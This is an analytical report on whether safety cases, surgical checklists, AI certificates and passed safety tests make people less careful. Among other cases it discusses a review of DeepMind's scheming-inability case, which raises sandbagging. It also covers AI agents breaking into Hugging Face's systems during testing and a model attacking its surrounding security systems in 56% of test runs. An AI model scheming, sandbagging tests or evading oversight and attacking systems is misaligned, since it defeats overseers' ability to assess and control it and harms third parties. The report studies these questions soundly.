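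Sujan and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and found no empirical evidence that requiring them works better than other kinds of regulation. Industries had adopted them because writing safety reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. A review of British rules for major chemical hazards, which require a similar document, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Railway accidents declined after safety cases became compulsory in 1994, but they had already been declining, and the railways were privatised at about the same time. A study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand was more favourable, but it reported the opinion of people in the industry, who accepted safety cases as the most effective approach.

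The method's supporters concede much of this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say the evidence for the method's value is poor, warn that it faces a crisis of legitimacy, and accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject other objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. They also note that few safety methods have better evidence, because accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data.

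Supporters of safety cases usually blame failures like the Nimrod's on poor practice. Haddon-Cave's criticisms fit this view. He objected to outsourcing the work, excluding the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and signing off the safety case unread, all of which depart from good practice. British regulators seem to agree with him. The armed forces still use safety cases and explain them in the manual *MASSC Issue 3*. The nuclear regulator, ONR, reproduces the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance to inspectors.

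Under this defence, any failed safety case can be dismissed as badly done, so no accident could count as evidence against the method. A regulator deciding whether to require safety cases has to consider how companies will write them under deadlines, and Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. A fairer test would compare typical safety cases with typical alternatives, such as detailed technical standards, at equal cost.

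Habli and colleagues also doubt that a safety case could have no effect, because it takes money that could have paid for other safety work. They argue that because many practitioners like safety cases, even a useless one would leave engineers with the impression that it was valuable. A useless safety case could therefore raise confidence without improving safety.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

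AI developers have quickly adopted safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that this work risks repeating the "paper safety" of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. In aerospace, engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are one part of the argument. Habli and colleagues had dismissed the idea that safety cases come only at the end of development as a misunderstanding of traditional industries, but according to Feakins and colleagues,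 it fairly describes much of the work on AI.

A safety case written late in development is especially open to confirmation bias, because by then the developer has spent a great deal on the model and wants to sell it, and an unfavourable conclusion would mean delay or retraining. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case does involve gathering evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. They also accept that researchers working on AI safety cases are not trying to produce rubber stamps.

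#### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

One guard against confirmation bias is to have outsiders attack the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two main steps:

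1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as shown by its poor results on test tasks.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias.

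The reviewers disputed the first step with two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, because ordinary controls let a single bad change through. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as a loss of more than $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both were accidents, but if a mistake can get past the controls, a harmful change that a model makes on purpose might too.

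On the second step, the reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. A model hiding its abilities could get the same scores as a model without them, as expected with a blind test. As in the aircraft example, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they judged that any numbers would be too subjective.

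They also found gaps similar to those in the Nimrod's safety case. The developer's safety case did not define "severe harm", specify how people would oversee the model, or make clear whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear how long the conclusion would hold. The safety case relied on the model lacking situational awareness, among other abilities, but the developer was working to strengthen situational awareness because it makes a model more useful.

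The comparison with the Nimrod has limits. BAE hid its open hazards from its customer, whereas Google DeepMind published its argument, its tests and several of its own doubts, and the reviewers praised it for this. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard required for a release. They found that the argument was weaker than it looked, but their findings do not show that it made anyone at Google DeepMind less careful.

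Outside review also takes a lot of time. One round took one person about four months of work, and a full exchange with the developer would take longer, while companies are under pressure to release models quickly. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. If only the most open companies face this scrutiny, their safety cases could look worse than those of rivals that publish nothing.

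#### Recording the doubts

A second safeguard is to write the case against safety next to the case for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The example pairs the argument for safety with a "negative account", a table of defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. The defeaters came from group discussions and from checking the logic of each step. One is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at stealth. Another is that two supposedly separate claims rest on the same method of testing. The table marks both as high in importance and still open.

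This makes doubts harder to forget and gives a decision-maker something to ask about. But the Nimrod file also listed many open hazards, and the people who signed it off did not read it. The paper correctly cautions that an open doubt is not evidence that the case will fail, but a hurried manager could take this as permission to ignore the list. Barrett and colleagues are stricter and want someone to assess, report and explicitly accept the risk from each remaining doubt before anyone relies on the case for a safety-critical system.

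Feakins and colleagues propose starting the safety case before training and revising it for as long as the system is in use. Its findings could then change the design, and outdated conclusions would be less likely to remain in it. A team that wants to release its model would still be biased, so this approach works best alongside outside review. No study has yet compared how carefully developers behave with and without any of these safeguards.

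### Surgical checklists

Checklists are much shorter than safety cases, and researchers have measured how checklists affect patients. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the change. Staff also knew researchers were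 watching, which may have made them more careful.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and complications barely changed. If the checklist had worked as well as it seemed to in the first study, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%.

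Ontario's hospitals were already safer, so the checklist had fewer lapses to correct. They also adopted it quickly across the whole province, and three months may have been too short for staff to learn to use it well. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals suggests that the checklist can work in a rich country. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations.

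#### What hospitals record and what staff do

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but reported use can differ greatly from actual use. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. In these operations, staff never carried out all 13 checks, and they carried out four on average.

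A team led by Pickering (2013) observed nearly 300 operations in England. Staff attempted the safety checks due before the incision in 87% of operations, but those due before the patient left the operating room in only 9%. When they attempted the earlier checks, they covered all the required information only 55% of the time.

Full completion does seem to matter. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) studied about 25,000 patients at a Dutch hospital before and after it adopted the checklist. After adjustment for how ill patients were, those with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying of those treated before adoption. Patients with partly completed or missing checklists did no better than the earlier patients. Some of the difference between full and partial completion may arise because staff skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

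#### Useless or harmful?

If staff tick a checklist without doing the checks, patients are about as safe as they were before it was introduced. The checklist causes harm only if people drop another precaution because they trust it, for example if a surgeon stops looking at the scan herself because the list has a box for it.

The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which leaves little room for overall harm. But as with injury rates at certified firms, this is a net effect, and it could hide a small loss of care about things the checklist does not mention. Studies of deaths and checklist completion cannot show whether this happens, so researchers would have to observe how often staff take precautions that are not on the list, before and after its introduction.

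Inaccurate records can create false confidence even if surgeons are as careful as ever. The surgical team at the children's hospital knew which checks it had skipped, but a manager who saw only the record would have believed that staff were doing all 13. She might reasonably have decided against extra training or a second safeguard. A study of the operating room would not detect that she had become less careful.

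## Do users and businesses check an AI system less when it is certified?

People often say they trust an AI system more when it is certified, and in one experiment they also said they would watch it less closely. No experiment has yet shown that people actually check a certified system's output less. Once people have used a system, its mistakes seem to affect their trust far more than its certificate does. There is less evidence about businesses. In March 2026 malware reached the software of a company that displayed two security credentials, but nobody has shown that the credentials had made its customers less careful.

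### Trust, vigilance and checking

Suppose a hospital laboratory buys a certified system that looks for bacteria in images. The laboratory could ask its technicians how much they trust the system and how closely they intend to watch it, but their answers would measure only stated trust and stated vigilance. To measure a precaution, the laboratory could count how many images the technicians look at themselves.

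A rise in trust is weak evidence that behaviour has changed. A technician may trust the system more and still look at every image because the laboratory's rules require it, or she may trust it no more than before but stop looking because she has a backlog. Trust and behaviour are related. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, an experiment on automated investment advice, stated trust explained 24% of the variation in how much money people handed over. However, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that trust can change while behaviour barely does.

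Fewer checks do not always mean more missed errors. A technician who skips the images that the system reads well, but still looks at the ones it reads badly, can check less without missing any errors. Some researchers therefore measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### When a certified system makes mistakes

In a study presented at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer ran the experiment that comes closest to covering trust, vigilance and reliance together. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of their paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 644 people worked online with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems and reliable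 with unreliable ones.

Before using the system, people trusted it more if they saw a certificate (an average of 3.53, against 3.19 without one) and were also less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). They had not yet seen any of its output, so experience with it cannot explain these differences. OwnYourAI reports them as an 11% rise in trust and a 5% fall in vigilance, but percentages mean little on a rating scale because they depend on how the answers are numbered. If the researchers had numbered every answer one lower, the same rise in trust would have been 16%.

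Moral licensing cannot explain the fall in vigilance, because the users had done nothing good. They may have felt better protected, or they may have thought the certificate covered more than it did. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre that announced the paper, stresses the second possibility, saying that certificates raised people's expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee. If certified systems outside the laboratory make fewer mistakes on average, a new user has some reason to expect fewer from this one and to relax a little. Relaxing becomes harmful when the system turns out to be unreliable and the user doesn't become more vigilant.

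The users in this experiment apparently did not stay relaxed. After they had worked with the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. The certificate indirectly lowered trust when the system performed badly, because people who had expected more of a certified system were more disappointed.

This is encouraging for systems that make frequent, obvious mistakes. A user who can recognise errors and sees 20 outputs from a system that is wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is only 18%, and most users will still have little besides the certificate to judge it by. Users will learn even more slowly if they cannot recognise errors, as when a patient asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug.

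#### Following good advice more often

In the same experiment, people working with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if the system was certified, which seems to contradict the worry about certificates. OwnYourAI concludes that certificates can guide people towards appropriate use, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting incorrect advice, which this result doesn't cover.

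The measure is called relative AI reliance. In its usual form, a person first gives an answer alone, then sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers take the cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right, and calculate:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the correct advice / all such cases

A second measure, relative self-reliance, is how often people who had the correct answer kept it when the advice was wrong. The first measure can improve while the second gets worse, because someone who follows all advice more readily will accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

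Suppose technicians use an AI system to help decide whether each of 100 images shows an infestation. Alone, they would be right 70% of the time. The system is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the technicians disagree with the system, they adopt its answer half the time if it has no certificate. If it has one, they adopt its answer 70% of the time, whether or not that answer is right.

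| First answer and advice | Images | Right in the end, no certificate | Right in the end, with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Technician wrong, system right | 18 | 9 | 12.6 |
| Technician right, system wrong | 28 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 63 |

The technicians make more mistakes even though their relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 70%, which looks like an improvement. If the certificate had made them more willing to accept correct advice but no more willing to accept wrong advice, they would have got almost 69 images right. The published result is compatible with either pattern, and the figures for wrong advice are needed to determine which one occurred.

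Something that makes people rely more on an AI system's correct answers sometimes also makes them rely more on its incorrect ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations from a language model had this effect. A certificate gives even less information than an explanation about which answers are right. It applies to the whole system, so it doesn't help a technician decide whether to believe the reading of a particular image.

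The usual procedure also makes it hard to observe the loss of care that matters most. Participants must give their own answer before they see the advice, so everyone examines every image at least once. In a busy laboratory, a technician might read the system's answer first and never form an opinion. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, concludes that relying on AI advice requires users to engage, which takes effort. If certificates make people less willing to make that effort, an experiment that requires it will miss the effect.

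### Do certificates reliably raise trust?

Results conflict on whether certificates raise people's trust in AI systems. This is a first test of whether certificates make people feel safer, because a certificate can hardly do that unless it changes what they think of the system.

The largest increases come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use such systems by 1.10 points. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06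 points, and the detailed label raised it by 2.63 points.

The simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment that it had in the first, which is odd because the imaginary system and the recruitment method were the same. Both samples came from social media and direct messages and consisted mostly of young, well-educated people. For the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people to match the British population by age, sex and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in competence from 4.27 to 5.06, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. It also raised intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04. The effect on trust was still substantial, at about two thirds of a standard deviation, and was much the same for choosing songs as for screening job applicants.

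The third experiment may even exaggerate the effect. People in the comparison group read that some AI systems had earned a certificate and that this one had not. Reading this may have lowered their trust in the system, which could explain part of the gap. In ordinary life, people who use an uncertified system seldom see such a notice.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI among 302 people, for both serious and trivial decisions. *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (MLO, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults in which certificates and approval by the Food and Drug Administration raised trust in medical AI. People were also 32.5% more likely to trust a system that performed at least as well as a medical professional.

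#### Experiments that found little or nothing

By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. OwnYourAI summarises another experiment, in which a newly invented seal on a breakfast recommendation system did not significantly change people's trust in the system or how well they felt they understood it.

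*Formal verification for robo-advisors* reports the most informative of these experiments because participants said what they would do as well as what they thought. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. The abstract gives the sum as €10,000, which must be an error, since the typical participant invested at least €50,000. The first group had an AI adviser with no credential. The second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German inspection company best known for testing cars. The third had one that had been mathematically proven to work correctly, and the fourth had a certified human adviser.

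| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no credential | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 5.4% |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 6.2% |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 7.5% |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.1% |

People trusted the AI advisers with credentials slightly less, but the differences in both trust and investment between the AI advisers were well within what chance would produce. The experimenters nevertheless emphasised the higher median investment for the proven adviser and suggested that credentials might affect behaviour without people noticing. This is possible, but people tended to enter round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median by thousands of euros. The proven adviser also had the largest share of people who invested nothing.

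The experiment also cannot rule out a modest effect. Sums varied so much between people that the 95% confidence interval runs from about €3,000 less for the proven adviser than for the one with no credential to about €12,000 more. The money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by trusting the wrong adviser.

People did feel more strongly that they understood how the adviser worked, what it could do and where its limits lay when it had a credential. Average scores were 2.95 for the adviser without a credential, 3.16 for the certified one and 3.30 for the proven one, but only the difference between the proven adviser and the one without a credential was clear. The text had told people little about how a mathematical proof works, and the experimenters thought many might not have understood it. Feeling that they understand a system without knowing much about it could give people false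 assurance, though here it did not lead them to trust the adviser more.

At the end of the experiment, half the participants were told that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain then trusted the adviser much more than those told of a loss, by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text gave market conditions as part of the reason. As in the bacteria experiment, results affected trust more than credentials did. Relying on results can still mislead people, because a careless adviser can be lucky for five years.

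After the advisers failed, trust in the credentialed ones did not clearly fall more than trust in the others. The drop varied somewhat across the four groups, but no two groups differed reliably, and if anything trust in the human adviser fell most. The evidence that failure disappoints people more when a system is certified therefore comes mainly from the bacteria experiment.

#### Why the results differ

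The results probably depend a good deal on what the experimenters told people about the credential. In the third of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, people read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. In the investment experiment, people with the certified adviser read that TÜV had tested it, but that the testing did not ensure that it worked correctly. That caveat could easily cancel the reassurance from the certification.

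*In seal we trust?* suggests that the issuer may matter too. But a trusted issuer is not enough, because TÜV's name alone did not raise trust in the investment adviser, even though TÜV is about as familiar as a German certifier can be. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* offers another explanation, taken from research on shopping websites, that seals help only when a site seems less trustworthy than some threshold. A system that screens job applicants might fall below that threshold and a bank's investment adviser above it. This would not explain why a label also helped a system that recommends songs.

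People can also misunderstand a seal without any change in their overall trust. In 1999 Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to websites with sound business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. Users could misread an AI certificate in the same way. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 ordinary users, in which the ordinary users viewed certification more favourably than the experts did.

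| Experiment | People | Effect on stated trust | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | Higher | Stated intention only |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Online sample | None in general, higher if people trusted the issuer | None |
| *Formal verification for robo-advisors* | 520 | None | Imaginary investment, no reliable change |
| OwnYourAI, on the bacteria experiment | 644 | Higher before use, no direct effect after | Following correct advice, more often with an unreliable system |

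The experiments suggest that a certificate raises trust when people hear that experts have endorsed the system but not about the limits of that endorsement. None of the experiments measured how often people opened a source, repeated a calculation or asked a colleague. The most direct sign that certificates reduce care is a small, short-lived fall in stated vigilance before use.

#### Systems without a certificate

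A certificate can also change how people treat other systems. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked people about a second, unlabeled AI system. People who had encountered a certified system trusted the unlabeled system's competence less than people who had not (3.92 versus 4.21) and were less inclined to use it (3.03 versus 3.32).

If people then check uncertified systems more carefully, certificates may shift caution between products as well as reduce it. This would help if certified systems really are safer, because people would spend their limited time on the systems that most need checking, but if the certificates are worthless, people will check the wrong systems. An experiment that covers only the certified product won't detect either effect.

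### LiteLLM's security credentials

Most participants in these experiments were consumers or imagined themselves as consumers. A business that buys an AI system may have a security team, a contract, and much more to lose. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* suggests that professional buyers might respond differently to a credential because they better understand its value. The available evidence on businesses comes from a single incident.

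LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface. It displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials that it had arranged through Delve, the compliance start-up that a former client has accused of faking reports. In March 2026, malware got into the code packages that LiteLLM publishes for developers to download and build into their own products.

The accusations date from the same month, and Delve's founders deny them. Even if they are true of some clients, they don't prove that LiteLLM's own reports were unsound. Nor does the malware, since attackers sometimes break into companies that have passed an honest audit.

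An attack on LiteLLM's packages is much closer to what these credentials cover than a wrong answer from a chatbot is. A customer who saw the credentials could reasonably have thought a successful attack somewhat less likely, but neither credential guarantees that every future release will be free of malicious code.

#### Did any customer check less?

For the credentials to have harmed a customer by making it careless, four things must be true:

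1. Someone at the customer knew about the credentials.
2. That person dropped or weakened a precaution because of them.
3. The precaution would otherwise have been in place when the malware arrived.
4. It would have stopped the malware or limited the damage.

No published evidence establishes all four for any customer.

Many users probably never saw the credentials. Developers often install a package with a single command, or let their tools fetch the newest version automatically, without visiting the maker's website. Developers who never saw the credentials cannot have checked the package less because of them. Purchasing and security teams at larger customers are more likely to have seen them, because they routinely ask for such reports.

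Those teams do not usually control the precautions that work best against a poisoned package. An engineering team can fix the exact version of a package it uses, wait a few days before accepting a new version, scan new code before running it, or limit the passwords and keys that the package can reach. Engineers commonly make these choices for all their packages at once, and most of those packages come from volunteers who have no certificate. So a company that automatically accepted every LiteLLM update probably did the same for its other packages.

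The credentials could still have had an effect at a company whose security team accepted a SOC 2 report in place of its usual inspection of how a supplier builds and releases software. An inspection might have found a weakness in LiteLLM's release process, and the team might then have told its engineers to be careful with updates. This is plausible, and the evidence would be in customers' private records of how they approved suppliers. Testimony given after an attack would be less reliable, because a customer that has lost data has a motive to shift some of the blame to the supplier and the auditor by saying it relied on a certificate.

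#### Fewer people looking

Businesses accept credentials partly so that they don't each have to inspect the same supplier. They therefore intend to do less checking themselves, and whether this does harm depends on the quality of the audit that replaces it.

Suppose that a supplier has 50 business customers, and that each would have a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness if it inspected the supplier itself. The chance that at least one finds it is:

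1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

If the supplier shows a certificate and only five customers still inspect the system, the chance that someone finds the weakness falls to 23%. An honest auditor with good access, who finds such weaknesses 95% of the time, would raise it to 96%, at far less expense than 50 separate inspections. An auditor who signs without looking would leave it at 23%. The customers' behavior is the same and equally sensible in both cases. Each customer who stops inspecting gives up only a 5% chance of finding the problem, and loses most of its protection because other customers stop too.

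The example assumes that customers report the weaknesses they find and that their inspections are independent. Customers who all send the same questionnaire will tend to miss the same things, so real inspections would probably catch less than 92%, and a certificate would have less to replace.

People may also be slow to stop relying on credentials that are sometimes wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people still relied on labels marking images as AI-generated when some of the labels were incorrect. Those labels described single images rather than a supplier's safety, and a wrong guess in the study did no damage, so security teams may well react faster to faulty credentials.

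The accusations against Delve are a better test of this than the malware. They gave customers of many suppliers a reason to doubt a credential at about the same time, whether or not anything had gone wrong at the supplier. If Delve's reports had led those customers to check less, they should have started checking more after hearing the accusations. An investigator could count the security questionnaires, inspections and requests for new audits that Delve's clients received before and after March 2026, and compare them with those received by similar suppliers that had used other auditors. The investigator would have to leave out LiteLLM, because the malware alone would have alarmed its customers. Alarm might also explain some of the increase elsewhere, so the investigator would need to see whether customers were still checking more a year later, or only until each supplier had a new certificate.

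## Do AI developers take more risk after passing safety tests?

AI developers often take fewer precautions with a model that passes a safety test, because their own rules allow it. Nobody has shown that they relax precautions further than those rules were meant to allow. Some developers have shortened their testing or loosened their rules in recent years, but competition explains this at least as well as good test results do. But in 2026 OpenAI delayed, restricted and cancelled models after worrying results.

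### A passed test as permission

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself about severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could create new routes.

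| Test result | What the framework requires |
|---|---|
| Below High | No safeguards against that particular danger |
| High | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

A model passes the safety tests by doing badly at dangerous tasks. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), no OpenAI model had been rated above High before August 2026.

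OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a lot to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when a model was reaching the Critical threshold. It then announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Its November outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes containing models during research and testing their alignment (how well they behave as intended) around internal use.

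### When the permission itself does harm

Giving fewer safeguards to models that pass can be sensible, since it saves effort for the models that need it. Whether it makes people safer depends on how good the test is. Suppose that a developer has one dangerous model among many harmless ones and does not know which it is. Without a test, it gives every model medium safeguards, which prevent 60% of the harm that the dangerous one would do. With a test, it gives strong safeguards (95%) to models that fail and light ones (40%) to models that pass. If the test catches dangerous models 80% of the time, the expected share of harm that still occurs is:

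0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16%

Now suppose that passing the test reassures staff so much that they neglect even the light safeguards, which then prevent only 10% of the harm.

| Chance that the test catches the dangerous model | Harm with no test | Harm if staff follow the rules | Harm if staff relax further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| 30% | 40% | 43.5% | 64.5% |

With the better test, the extra carelessness cancels a quarter of the gain. The rules do harm with the worse test, even if everyone follows them, because the dangerous model usually passes and then gets lighter safeguards than it would have without a test. An investigator who finds that a developer takes fewer precautions after passing a test therefore needs to check whether the rules allowed this and whether the test was good enough to justify them.

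A developer can follow its own safety rules and still leave gaps in protection, as an incident in the summer of 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's safety framework did not require the extra protection during development that Critical models need, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. The company later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

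The High rating may have led staff to think that a model needed less protection in the laboratory than on the market. Or they may not have foreseen that a model under test would attack another company, in which case the rating made no difference.

### Shorter tests and looser rules

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. It was also competing with several companies that were releasing models quickly. If good results on earlier safety tests had led OpenAI to shorten testing, testing time should have fallen more after clear passes than after worrying results, but comparing two models cannot show whether it did.

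OpenAI loosened its safety framework in the same month. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second explicitly allows competitors' releases to influence how much risk OpenAI accepts.

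OpenAI loosened its rules when they were about to become more burdensome. Two months later, in June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. A company under commercial pressure might loosen its rules at such a point even if it had never passed a safety test, so the timing does not suggest that good results had made OpenAI complacent.

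Anthropic rewrote its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also argued that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)), so rivals' conduct matters to how the company sets its rules.

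Cutting the staff who look for danger would be a more direct sign that a company is taking less care. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, and it paused some of its training within weeks.

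### What OpenAI did after worrying results

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is the best-documented case of a developer responding to its own tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and pauses internal work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
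| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges its new safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited group |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that it has cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

Some of these precautions had significant drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. A company that wanted tests only for publicity would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks.

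The pause was short, though. OpenAI released the model four weeks after announcing that it might be rated Critical, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get access within days. Good results on new tests helped to justify the release. In one test, agents faced extremely hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

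Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is far better at hacking, and if each successful request did more than about five times as much damage, total damage would still rise. OpenAI had other layers of protection, so the figures don't show that total damage did rise, but they show why a product that scores better on a safety test isn't necessarily safer.

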